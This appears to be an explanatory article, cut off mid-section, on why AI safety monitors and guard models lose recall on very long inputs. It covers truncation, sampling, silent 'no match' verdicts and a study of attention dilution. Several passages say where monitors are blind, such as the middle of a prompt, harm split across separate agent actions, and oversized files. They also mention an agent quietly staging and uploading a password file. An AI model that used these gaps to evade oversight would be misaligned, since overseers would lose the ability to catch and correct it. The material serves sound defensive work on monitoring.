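# How safety monitors lose accuracy as AI inputs grow to millions of tokens

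## What safety monitors read and how long their inputs have become

A safety monitor is an automated system that runs alongside an AI model, usually a large language model, and reads its inputs, outputs, actions or internal states to detect harm. It looks for such things as a request for help with a bioweapon, an answer that gives that help, or a command that copies a user's files to a stranger's server. Companies that offer these models to the public use monitors because training alone does not make a model refuse every harmful request.

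Language models process text in small units called tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters long, and 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words. Developers built and tested many monitors on short text. As of late 2026, a single request to a leading model can hold about a million tokens, and the record of one AI agent's work can be even longer. A monitor that catches a harmful paragraph presented alone may miss the same paragraph among a million tokens of harmless text.

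### Guard models, prompted monitors and probes

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to mark text as safe or unsafe. It receives a prompt, a reply or both, often with a list of forbidden categories. It returns a label and sometimes the category of harm. Most guard models also return a probability that other software can use as a score. Guard models are usually small enough to run on every message.

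A prompted monitor is a general language model working from an instruction. The developer describes the harms to look for, pastes in the text and asks for a verdict, which may be true or false, a suspicion score or a page of reasoning. The developer can change the definition of harm by editing the instruction, without new training, but this approach needs a larger model and gives slower answers.

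A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the long list of numbers the model computes for each token, instead of text. The simplest version gives token $t$ the score $s_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$, where $h_t$ is the list of activations at that token, $w$ and $b$ are values learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A probe adds little computation because the monitored model has already produced the activations, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use one. A million-token input produces a million scores, so the monitor needs a rule for combining them into one verdict.

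### Prompts, outputs and agent transcripts

The user supplies the prompt, so an attacker who poses as a user controls every word of it. The model's outputs are usually shorter. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for that model, lists a limit of 922,000 tokens for input and 128,000 for output. The protections OpenAI announced with the model include automated checks meant to block harmful responses. An output monitor often needs the prompt as well, since a list of chemicals can be harmless after one question and dangerous after another.

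The third kind of text that monitors read is agent transcripts. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools to run commands, edit files and open web pages, and it reads each result before deciding on the next step. Its transcript records every message, tool call and tool result. A single tool result can be a whole file, so transcripts grow quickly. They also mix text from the user, the model and strangers whose web pages the agent opened. The monitor may be looking for misbehavior by the model itself, and the evidence may be a single line in one command.

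Monitors also differ in when they act. Some must give a verdict before the AI responds or acts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes one such arrangement, in which a less capable model usually answers when safeguards flag a query about cybersecurity or biology. Other monitors examine the record afterwards. By default, Anthropic requires customers of its Fable models to accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring, which leaves time for a slower review.

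A blocking monitor has seconds at most to decide, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. When it monitors an agent, it must also make a new decision at every action, using a transcript that keeps growing and doesn't show what happens next. A reviewing monitor can take longer and read the whole episode, including the consequences of each action, but the harm may already be done by then. For example, the agent may have sent files to a stranger's server.

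### Recall, false-positive rate and threshold

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Most monitors give each case a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the operator picks, so both numbers depend on that threshold. The table shows an invented monitor's results on 1,000 cases, 20 harmful and 980 harmless.

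| Threshold | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 90% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold catches six more harmful cases but adds 39 false alarms. At the lower setting, 49 of the 67 flagged cases are harmless. Even a small false-positive rate produces this many false alarms because harmless cases are so much more common than harmful ones. In real traffic, harm is usually far rarer than one case in 50, which gives operators a reason to set high thresholds.

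A recall figure therefore means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. Both rates can also change with input length. If scores fall as harmless text is added around a harmful passage, a threshold chosen on short inputs will miss cases it used to catch. If scores rise, it will overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

### The growth of context windows and transcripts

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, everything in a request counts towards this limit, including the instructions, every earlier message, tool results, images, documents, and tool definitions. The answer the model writes also counts.

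Early language models could process about 8,000 tokens, and later ones 32,000 or 128,000, according to Google's *Long context*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro introduced a one-million-token window in early 2024, and others followed within about a year and a half. The Chinese model Qwen2.5-Turbo went from 128,000 tokens to a million, according to Simon Willison's November 2024 blog post *Qwen*. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 also reached a million, and Meta advertised ten million for Llama 4. On 13 March 2026, Anthropic made million-token windows generally available for two newer models at no extra charge per token, according to Willison's *20 posts tagged “long-context”*.

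A million tokens is about 50,000 lines of code or eight average English novels, by Google's reckoning.

The leading models of late 2026 have stayed near that mark. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has a window of one million tokens, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which 922,000 can be input, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in the software directory TrustList. Google's Gemini 4 models have a window of 1,048,576 tokens, according to the website AI Toolbox. The window also depends on the product. The same site puts it at 32,000 tokens in the Gemini app for people without a paid plan, so a monitor there reads much shorter prompts than one on the developer interface.

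Earlier benchmarks for agent monitoring rarely contain transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens, but in 2026 the coding transcripts that monitors had to classify often exceeded 500,000. A transcript can also grow to several times the length of the agent's context window. When a conversation nears the window's limit, a technique called compaction replaces its earlier parts with a summary so the agent can continue. Anthropic recommends compaction as the main strategy for long agent tasks. In its own testing, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.2 can work for days and direct more than a thousand subagents, which are copies or smaller models that each do part of the job. If each of a thousand subagents produced 100,000 tokens, the full record would be 100 million tokens long.

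So a monitor with the same window as the agent may still be unable to read everything the agent did, even if the agent filled its window only once. GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens but accepts only 922,000 as input, so a second copy acting as monitor could not read a full window in a single request. Some of the cheaper models that a builder might prefer as monitors have smaller windows. Claude Haiku 4.5, the fastest model in the comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, has a window of 200,000 tokens, although its successor Haiku 5.5 has a million on paid chat plans, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*.

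### Why a large window does not mean even use of its contents

A model's window size limits how much text it accepts but doesn't determine how well it uses text at every point in the window. Part of the difficulty comes from attention, the operation through which each token draws information from others. For each token, the model computes a relevance score $z_i$ for every token $i$ it can draw on, then converts the scores into weights, $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which always add up to one. Every added token therefore takes a share of a fixed total. Suppose one important token scores 10 points above all the rest, which tie. It receives about 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, but about 2% among a million. Real models run many such operations in parallel and can learn larger gaps between scores, so this example illustrates the difficulty but doesn't predict any model's accuracy. Long inputs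 also require more computation, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length. Some models reduce this computation by letting most tokens draw only on their neighbours in certain layers. The primer *Gemma 4* describes a Google model that alternates these local layers with full ones. In a local layer, the number of pairs grows with $n \cdot w$ instead of $n^2$, where $n$ is the length of the input and $w$ is the size of the neighbourhood.

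The best-known measurements come from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The researchers hid a sentence (the needle) in essays or scientific papers, asked a question that the sentence answered, and added irrelevant text without changing the question. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the needle had less in common with the question's wording, although the stronger models could answer those same questions when the input was short. Adding one distractor, a sentence on the same topic that gives the wrong answer, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. Chroma also tested 306 questions about past conversations. Every model scored much higher when given only the 300 or so relevant tokens than when given the full history of about 113,000. Letting models reason before answering raised both scores but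 didn't close the gap.

Chroma works on retrieval software, which picks out short passages for a model to read, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but it published its code. The report does not explain the decline, and the models it tested are all now several generations old.

Newer models still lose accuracy as inputs grow. In one harder test, multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), a model must find, for example, the third of several nearly identical requests in a long conversation. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on the second version of the test, the best result of any frontier model at a million tokens. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks, partly by using its own notes. But the company's developer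 documentation, which covers Fable 5, still warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

### Finding a named fact and noticing unrequested harm

Models score close to perfect on the simplest needle tests, but these scores don't show that a model would make a good monitor. Google cites about 99% accuracy for finding a single needle, but adds that accuracy drops when there are several things to find, and that someone who wants 100 facts at that level of accuracy would probably have to send 100 separate requests. A monitor's instructions usually list many kinds of harm to check for at once, so its task is closer to finding several needles.

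The larger difference is that a monitor's question gives fewer clues to where the answer is. One of the questions in Chroma's tests, "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", shares most of its words with the sentence that answers it. A monitor gets a question more like "Did the agent do anything harmful?", and the answer may be a command that uploads a folder to an unfamiliar address, which has almost no words in common with the question. Whether the upload is harmful may depend on something the user said 400,000 tokens earlier, such as a request for a backup to that address. The surrounding text is also full of distractors, because coding agents routinely delete files, change permissions and download programs for legitimate reasons.

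Chroma's finding about loosely matched needles suggests that length should reduce accuracy most here, though none of its experiments involved detecting harm. Chroma also found that models located needles more easily in shuffled sentences than in coherent prose, which points to the same conclusion because real transcripts are coherent.

Errors are also harder to notice in detection than in retrieval. Someone who asks for a named fact usually knows that the text contains it, so a reply of "not found" is visibly wrong. A monitor reads transcripts that are nearly all harmless, so "nothing found" is almost always the right answer. A miss looks the same as a correct verdict on a harmless transcript, and the operator learns of it only by planting harmful cases or after the damage is done. In tests with planted cases, frontier models missed more dangerous actions as transcripts grew, despite their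 high retrieval scores.

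## Choosing which part of a long input to read

A builder can avoid some of this loss by giving the monitor less text. This is often necessary anyway, because a monitor with a 32,000-token window can read only 3.2% of a million-token input in one pass. Judging every piece separately would cover the rest but requires many more monitor calls. Otherwise, the builder needs a rule for choosing what the monitor reads.

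If a harmful passage is equally likely to be anywhere in the input, a monitor's overall recall is $c \cdot r$, where $c$ is the share of the input it reads and $r$ is its recall on the text it reads. A monitor that recognises 95% of the harmful passages it reads, but reads only 3.2% of the input, has an overall recall of about 3%.

### Keeping the start, the end or both

Keeping only the start of a long input gives the monitor the developer's instructions and the user's first request but drops everything after the cutoff. In an agent transcript, this removes most of the agent's actions, because instructions and tool definitions take up part of the monitor's input limit before the agent acts.

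Google Cloud applies this rule in two parts of Model Armor, a service that screens the prompts and replies of its customers' AI applications. The check for malicious links covers only the first 256 web addresses in a text, so in a document with 300 links, the last 44 go unchecked. Exclusion rules, which let a customer exempt chosen words or patterns from a filter, apply only to the first 130,000 tokens.

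Keeping only the end of the input preserves the latest messages and actions, which a blocking monitor needs most, but loses the earlier instructions needed to interpret them. In the earlier example of the uploaded folder, the monitor would miss the user's request for a backup and might raise a false alarm. If the user had instead said that the folder must never leave the machine, the monitor might treat the upload as routine.

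A builder can split the allowance and keep 16,000 tokens from each end. The monitor then receives both the original task and the latest step, but not the 968,000 tokens in the middle, where an agent does most of its work. If software joins the two halves without marking the cut, a question from the first hour may also appear to lead straight to an action from the last. Adding a line that states how many tokens are missing at least marks the record as partial.

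All three rules are predictable, so an attacker who knows the rule also knows where to put the harmful text.

### Reading only the latest action

Some monitors read only the newest item. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* describes a plugin for a gateway, which is software that routes a company's requests to AI models. By default, the plugin has Model Armor check only the last user message, and Kong recommends keeping that setting "for highest accuracy". The advice makes sense if harmless older messages lower the score of a harmful new one.

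This rule covers more than 3.2% of the input when the monitor runs repeatedly, because that figure describes a single check. A monitor that reads each new action as the agent works has read all of them by the end. A monitor that reads the last 32,000 tokens at every step also reads everything, as long as no step adds more than that. If the agent opens a file of 100,000 tokens, the monitor misses 68,000 of them, and later checks won't go back to them.

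The monitor still misses harm that no single action reveals. An agent might copy a password file into a temporary folder, then upload the folder an hour later along with some test results. Each action looks ordinary on its own. A user can likewise spread a dangerous request over several messages, each harmless when read alone.

### Sampling segments at random

If a monitor reads randomly chosen segments, an attacker can't predict which parts of the input it will skip. Suppose the software cuts a million-token input into 250 segments of 4,000 tokens and the monitor reads 25 of them, chosen at random. If one segment is harmful, the monitor has a 10% chance of reading it. If five are harmful, the chance of reading at least one is about 41%.

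In general, with $N$ segments of which $m$ are harmful, a sample of $k$ includes at least one harmful segment with probability

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain no harmful segment. When $m$ is small compared with $N$, $1 - (1 - k/N)^m$ gives nearly the same answer and is easier to compute.

The result depends heavily on $m$. With 20 harmful segments, the same 25 reads find at least one 89% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five harmful segments, the monitor would have to read 112 segments, or 45% of the input. To have the same chance of finding a single harmful segment, it would have to read 238 of the 250, so sampling would save almost no reading.

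These figures also hold only if the monitor recognises every harmful segment it reads. If it recognises 80% of them, the chance of catching a single harmful segment falls from 10% to 8%, and the chance of catching at least one of five falls from 41% to about 34%.

Sampling does worst when the harm is clear only from two segments read together, as with the password file. A sample of 25 segments has about a 1% chance of including both.

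### Sampling by a cheap risk score

A classifier that takes little compute can score all 250 segments first and pass the highest-scoring ones to a better monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies this idea to whole exchanges between a user and a model. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange, and a more accurate one that uses more compute examines only those the first one flags. Because a flag from the first classifier leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the builder can set the first threshold low without annoying many users. OpenAI uses a related method, LASER, to choose data for safety evaluations. It combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth examining.

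The low-compute classifier still reads the whole input, but the better monitor reads only the segments that the classifier ranks highest. If the classifier ranks a harmful segment among its top 25 four times out of five, the better monitor has an 80% chance of reading that segment, compared with 10% if it read 25 segments chosen at random.

The remaining fifth is a more persistent problem than a miss in a random sample. A new random sample may include a segment that the last one left out, but a classifier that doesn't recognise a kind of harm will rank segments containing it low every time. A builder might therefore use 20 reads on the highest-scoring segments and five on random picks from the other 230. Those five have only about a 2% chance of including any particular segment, but over thousands of inputs they show what the classifier tends to overlook.

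### OpenAI's random 5% sample

OpenAI does something similar with the agents it uses internally. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to further review.

A sample of this kind is a poor way to catch a rare event. If one unflagged transcript is harmful, a 5% sample will miss it 95% of the time. If ten are harmful, the chance of finding at least one is 40%. Sampling is much better at catching repeated misbehavior. If an agent misbehaves in the same way in 100 transcripts, the sample will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

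The sample is more useful for estimating how much the other monitors miss. In a hypothetical case, reviewers examine 5,000 of 100,000 unflagged transcripts and find ten harmful ones. Each sampled transcript represents 20, so the estimate is 200 harmful transcripts among the 100,000. If the monitors had correctly flagged 300 others, their estimated recall would be 300 out of 500, or 60%.

Ten is a small count, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 370. Finding no harmful transcripts in a sample doesn't rule them out either. If 58 of the 100,000 transcripts were harmful, a 5% sample would miss all of them about one time in 20. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful transcripts they read, their estimate will be half the true number.

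### Input limits of deployed monitors

Existing guard models and moderation services often have input limits far below those of the AI models they protect. The table compares Model Armor's limit with those given in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* and Sightengine's *What is the maximum text length?*. The last column assumes four characters per token and no overlap between pieces.

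| Monitor | Limit per request | What happens with longer text | Pieces needed for a million tokens |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Meta, Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | Meta asks the caller to split it | 1,954 |
| Microsoft, Azure text analysis | 10,000 characters | The caller has to shorten or split it | 400 |
| Sightengine, text classification | 10,000 characters | The caller has to arrange a higher limit | 400 |
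| Google Cloud, Model Armor filters for prompt injection, responsible AI and child sexual abuse material | 65,536 tokens | The filter reports a skipped check unless it finds a match | 16 |
| Google Cloud, Model Armor filter for sensitive data | 130,000 tokens | The filter reports a skipped check unless it finds a match | 8 |

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small guard model that detects jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to override a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in third-party material. For long prompts, Meta recommends scanning segments in parallel. The 10,000-character limit for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, comes from the 2023 version of the interface, but newer software still uses the same figure. *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*, part of the documentation for the LiteLLM gateway, describes splitting long prompts at 10,000 characters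 and submitting each chunk to Azure's check for prompt attacks.

Other software rejects long text outright. Drupal's *Input Length Limit Guardrail* describes a website component that blocks any input over a set length, by default 5,000 characters or tokens. A site owner can apply the limit to the last user message or to the whole conversation. Limiting the whole conversation matters more here because a long conversation can consist entirely of short messages.

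For some services the limit is hard to find. OpenAI's guide to its free moderation service gives a size limit of 20 MB for images but doesn't give one for text. The fact sheet on the underlying model, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), breaks accuracy down by category of harm but not by length of text. In an old post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Moderation raises 429 rate limit error for long input*, a user reported that one text passed at 5,999 characters and failed at 6,000. The error message was about too many requests, so a developer might have waited and sent the same text again, only for it to fail again. The post may not reflect how the service works today, but it shows why developers should test long inputs before relying on the documentation.

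Documented limits also change quickly. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* listed a limit of 2,000 tokens for Model Armor's prompt injection filter in June 2025. Google Cloud listed 10,000 by August 2026 and 65,536 by November, which is still under 7% of a million tokens. The limit can depend on how a customer connects to the service as well as on the filter, because Google Cloud sets no token limit when Model Armor screens text as it streams.

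### How silent truncation produces a "safe" verdict

Many monitors return either "match" or "no match", and the surrounding software continues when it receives "no match". If a monitor silently drops everything past its input limit, it can return "no match" either because it found nothing harmful in the text or because the harmful part was cut off. The software receives the same result in both cases, so it can continue even though the monitor never processed the harmful passage.

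Operators won't see this problem in the usual statistics. Text that the monitor doesn't read can't cause false alarms, so truncation tends to lower the false-positive rate. An operator who tracks only complaints from legitimate users might conclude that the monitor works better on long inputs than on short ones.

Google Cloud's documentation from June 2025 describes a service with this weakness. If a text exceeded a filter's limit, "the accuracy of the detection is reduced, but no error is returned". J C (2025), a user of a different Azure feature that checks whether an AI's answer is supported by its source documents, reported a similar fault in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*. J C wrote that a request of 750 characters correctly returned "true", while one of 751 returned "false" with no error. The documented limit was 7,500 characters, and the service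 reported that the text was too long only above that limit. This is one customer's account, and J C was asking Microsoft whether the service or its documentation was wrong.

Model Armor now returns a third result, "execution skipped", when a text is over the limit and the filter finds no match. The result includes a message that gives the reason. The operator can then reject the input, split it and try again, or send it to a monitor with a larger window. The operator can also count how often this happens, which silent truncation makes impossible.

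A third answer helps only if the software acts on it. According to LiteLLM's *Model Armor*, that gateway by default blocks any request with an attachment over Model Armor's 4 MB limit, but an operator can change one setting to let the attachment through without a scan. If 2% of legitimate requests are too long, blocking them may cause far more interruptions than the monitor's ordinary false alarms. If they are let through instead, an attacker can easily avoid the monitor by sending a bigger file.

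Checks can also be missed for reasons other than length. Promptfoo, which makes testing software, notes in *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* that Google's Vertex AI platform can carry on without Model Armor when that service is unavailable, so a normal reply doesn't prove that anything was screened. Promptfoo advises operators to record skipped checks separately from clean results. OpenAI's moderation service can return an error instead of scores, and software that checks only for a flag may miss the error. The service also doesn't check the names and descriptions of an agent's tools, whatever their length, so it would miss a harmful instruction placed there.

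Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports how much of the input its guardrail covered. The response format in *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* includes two character counts, which *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage* defines as the number the guardrail covered and the total. If the counts were 40,000 and 4,000,000, the operator would know that the verdict was based on 1% of the input, but not which 1%. Equal counts would show that the guardrail covered all the text, but it could still be less accurate than on a short input.

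## Giving the whole input to a guard model

If a guard model's window is large enough, the builder can submit the whole input. The share read, $c$, is then 1, so overall recall equals $r$, the monitor's recall on the text it reads. But developers usually measure $r$ on short text, and for most guard models $r$ drops steeply when harmless text surrounds the harmful passage.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured this drop for 13 open guard models. They took short prompts and replies, labelled safe or unsafe, from 17 public safety benchmarks and placed each one as a needle in filler from English Wikipedia. They checked the filler with several guard models and discarded any piece that at least one of them marked unsafe. The finished texts had eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words, with the needle at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. The correct verdict on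 each text was the needle's label. The longest texts come to roughly 41,000 to 55,000 tokens by Google's rule of thumb.

### Recall from 256 to 32,768 words

Mean recall on unsafe text fell by about 50 points between the shortest and longest texts. Recall on safe text, the share of harmless texts that a model labels safe, changed by only 1.3 points on average. These averages cover 15 results because Chen and colleagues scored two Qwen3Guard models twice, once counting their third possible answer, "controversial", as unsafe (the strict score) and once counting it as safe (the loose score). The table shows eight of the 15 results, with recall on safe text converted to a false-positive rate.

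| Guard model | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False-positive rate, 256 words | False-positive rate, 32,768 words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.36% | 13.73% | 0.09% | 16.25% | 43.06% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.45% | 6.73% | 0.00% | 4.25% | 0.00% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.50% | 9.09% | 7.27% | 7.38% | 1.38% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78.05% | 36.91% | 16.86% | 13.69% | 45.94% |
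| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.41% | 17.09% | 25.09% | 7.88% | 15.00% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.86% | 79.95% | 33.45% | 15.25% | 4.75% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.86% | 86.95% | 50.32% | 32.81% | 22.19% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.73% | 81.27% | 68.91% | 18.88% | 20.06% |

At the longest length, WildGuard flagged two of 2,200 unsafe texts. Those texts probably didn't fit in the 32,000-token window of its base model, Mistral 7B. The window limit can't be the whole explanation, because WildGuard's recall was already below 14% at 4,096 words, which fit easily. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost the least recall, 15 points, with about two-thirds of the drop between 16,384 and 32,768 words.

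The small average change in recall on safe text combines two opposite trends. In 11 of the 15 results, false alarms became rarer as the text grew, and ShieldGemma labelled all of the longest texts safe. For WildGuard and NemotronGuardV3, false alarms became much more common, mainly because they often failed to answer in the required format. At 32,768 words, 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuardV3's were unreadable, and the study counted each of these as a wrong answer. By that count, both models flagged harmless texts more often than harmful ones. An operator could instead treat an unreadable output as a skipped check and send the text to another monitor.

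Chen and colleagues describe recall as falling monotonically with length, which is true of the average but not of every model. NemotronGuardV2's recall rose from 17% at 4,096 words to 25% at 32,768, and recall for NemotronGuardV3 and LlamaGuard4 rose slightly over the last doubling in length.

The false-positive rates are probably higher than an operator would see in ordinary traffic, because some of the safe needles come from benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench, whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones. Even so, the two most robust models flagged about a fifth of the longest harmless texts.

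### The needle's position and the text around it

Guard models found needles more often at the start or end of a prompt than in the middle. At 256 words, mean recall was 7 points higher at the start and end than at the three positions between them. At 16,384 words, the gap was 31 points. When the length doubled to 32,768 words, recall at the end position fell from 55% to 31%, and its advantage collapsed.

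In replies, by contrast, recall was highest at every length when the needle was at the start, and no better when it was at the end than in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that guard models look for the user's instruction at both ends of a prompt but judge a reply mainly by how it begins. Position also affected some models more than others. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard scored fairly evenly across positions at 8,192 and 16,384 words, while NemotronReasoning-4B scored 44 points higher at the ends than in the middle.

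In these results, guard models do worst on the middle of a prompt, which reduces the benefit of submitting the whole prompt. A monitor that keeps only the two ends already covers the parts where guard models do best, and an attacker who knew these results would put the harmful text in the middle.

The topic of the filler had a smaller effect. Recall was 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on the same subject as the needle than when it was random. Chroma found the reverse for retrieval, where a sentence on the same topic lowered accuracy, possibly because a related sentence can supply a wrong answer to a factual question. A guard model only has to classify the text as safe or unsafe, and related text may push it towards "unsafe".

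### Separating dilution from length

When filler surrounds a needle, two things change at once. The text becomes longer, and the needle becomes a smaller share of it. If the needle has $|x_n|$ words and the text has $L$, that share is

$$s = \frac{|x_n|}{L}$$

A 100-word needle makes up 39% of a 256-word text but 0.3% of a 32,768-word text. To separate the effect of length from the effect of dilution, Chen and colleagues built a second set of texts filled entirely with copies of the unsafe needle, so the texts grow longer without diluting the unsafe content.

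| Text around the needle | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless filler | 76.04% | 25.10% | 50.94 points |
| Copies of the needle | 85.41% | 67.50% | 17.91 points |

The figures are means over the 13 models, using the strict score for Qwen3Guard. If the two effects are additive, dilution accounts for about two-thirds of the loss and length for the other third. The figures support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that dilution is the main cause, but the 18-point loss from length is still large. That loss includes cases where the text exceeded a model's context window.

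The comparison is imperfect because repetition keeps the harmful share constant but also gives the model hundreds of chances to detect the harm. A long text made of one repeated request is also unlike what users normally send, and a model might flag it for that reason alone.

Researchers disagree about whether length alone harms language models in general. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded exam questions to 30,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 questions word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Models also lost accuracy when the padding was blank space, and when the researchers masked it so the models couldn't use it.

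In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes the masking test. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers that models use to track word order, and such gaps don't occur in training. In a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens, masked filler lowered one small model's accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible barely lowered it. Statements that competed with the right answer cut accuracy to between 11% and 21%.

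Liu's result doesn't directly apply to guard models, which lost most of their recall in neutral Wikipedia text. One likely reason is that Liu's question mentions an object that also appears in the sentence that answers it, while a guard model gets no such clue. Liu's retrieval tests also used models with at most 3 billion parameters, smaller than any of the guard models in *LongGuard*.

### From attention to the verdict

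Chen and colleagues then examined the internals of six of the guard models, tracing the failure from attention to scores to verdict. They first measured how attention from the last input token, where the model computes its answer, is divided among the needle, the filler and the surrounding instructions. From the shortest to the longest texts, the needle's share of attention fell by a factor of between 3.0 and 5.1, while the filler's share rose. Over the same range, a needle of fixed length shrinks 128-fold as a share of the text. The models therefore focus on the needle, but not enough to make up for the filler. When the text was filled with copies of the needle instead, attention to unsafe material rose with length.

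The next step is the score for each possible answer. Before a model writes its verdict, it gives every candidate word a raw score, called a logit and written $\ell$. Chen and colleagues define the margin as

$$\text{margin} = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe})$$

The verdict is "unsafe" when the margin is above zero. If "safe" and "unsafe" are the only possible answers, the probability of "unsafe" is $1/(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, so a margin of 2 gives 88% and a margin of −2 gives 12%. On unsafe texts, the average margin shrank in all six models as filler was added. In several models, the margin dropped below zero for many of these texts, so the verdict changed to "safe" and the model missed the harm.

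When copies of the needle replaced the filler, margins held steady or rose in most of the six models. The 18-point loss from length in the earlier table therefore probably comes largely from the other seven models.

Because the margin shrinks on long inputs, an operator who can read the scores could also lower the threshold for those inputs, so that a margin of −1, for instance, still counts as a flag. How well this would work depends on whether margins on harmless texts shrink too. Chen and colleagues measured margins only on unsafe texts, so their results don't show whether this happens.

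Attention, margin and recall could all fall together simply because each depends on length. To check, Chen and colleagues computed partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together after removing what a third explains. For quantities $x$ and $y$ and a third quantity $z$, the partial correlation is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

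Here $z$ is the logarithm of the length, and the data are 48 averages, one for each of the six models at each of the eight lengths.

| Pair | Correlation | After removing length |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The correlations remain strong, so a shared dependence on length doesn't explain them. However, the link between margin and recall is nearly guaranteed, because recall on these texts is the share with a margin above zero. The link between attention and margin is informative, but it rests on only six models, since the eight averages from each model aren't independent. It may also partly reflect lasting differences between models, which controlling for length doesn't remove.

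### What the interventions establish about cause

To test whether lost attention causes misses or is only correlated with them, Chen and colleagues also changed what the models could attend to. In texts of 8,192 words or more, the six models caught 47.8% of the unsafe cases. When the researchers left only the needle and the instructions visible, recall rose to 70.2%. When they replaced the visible needle with an equal amount of filler, recall fell to 24.0%.

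The first result shows that the models can still recognise many of these needles once the filler is gone. It doesn't show how the filler interfered, because hiding the filler removes all its effects at once. The second result rules out the idea that shortening the text in any way would raise the share flagged, although a fall was expected with the harmful passage hidden. The models still flagged 24.0% of the texts when they could see nothing harmful, so some of the original 47.8% may have been flags unrelated to the needle.

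A more precise test changed the attention and left the text alone. Only a few of a model's parallel attention operations, called heads, do most of the work of finding the needle. In the six guard models, the top 5% of heads supplied between 28% and 52% of all attention to it. Chen and colleagues identified useful heads by comparing attention per token on the needle with attention per token on the filler:

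$$\sigma = \frac{A_{\text{needle}} / |\text{needle}|}{A_{\text{filler}} / |\text{filler}|}$$

Here $A$ is the attention a head gives to each part and $|\cdot|$ is the number of tokens in that part. They chose the 5% of heads that ranked highest on this ratio across all eight lengths. Most of these heads also rank high in the general models that the guard models were built from, so safety training seems to strengthen heads that already find relevant text rather than create new ones.

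Chen and colleagues multiplied the last token's attention to the needle by two, four or eight in the selected heads, then rescaled the attention weights to sum to one. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change in heads picked at random lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. This is the study's best evidence that attention to the needle affects recall, because the text stayed the same and larger changes in attention produced larger gains.

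However, multiplying attention by eight recovered only 6.4 points, while hiding the filler recovered about 22. Part of the difference may be because the change affected only a twentieth of the heads and only the last token. Filler could also interfere earlier, while the model is processing each passage. Lost attention to the needle is therefore one cause of the misses, but the experiments don't show what share of them it explains.

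### Sharpening selected attention heads

An operator can't multiply attention to a needle without knowing where it is. Chen and colleagues' practical version, attention-head sharpening, makes the chosen heads concentrate more on whatever already scores highest. Sharpening divides every relevance score $z_i$ by a number $\tau$ below 1 before the model converts the scores into weights:

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

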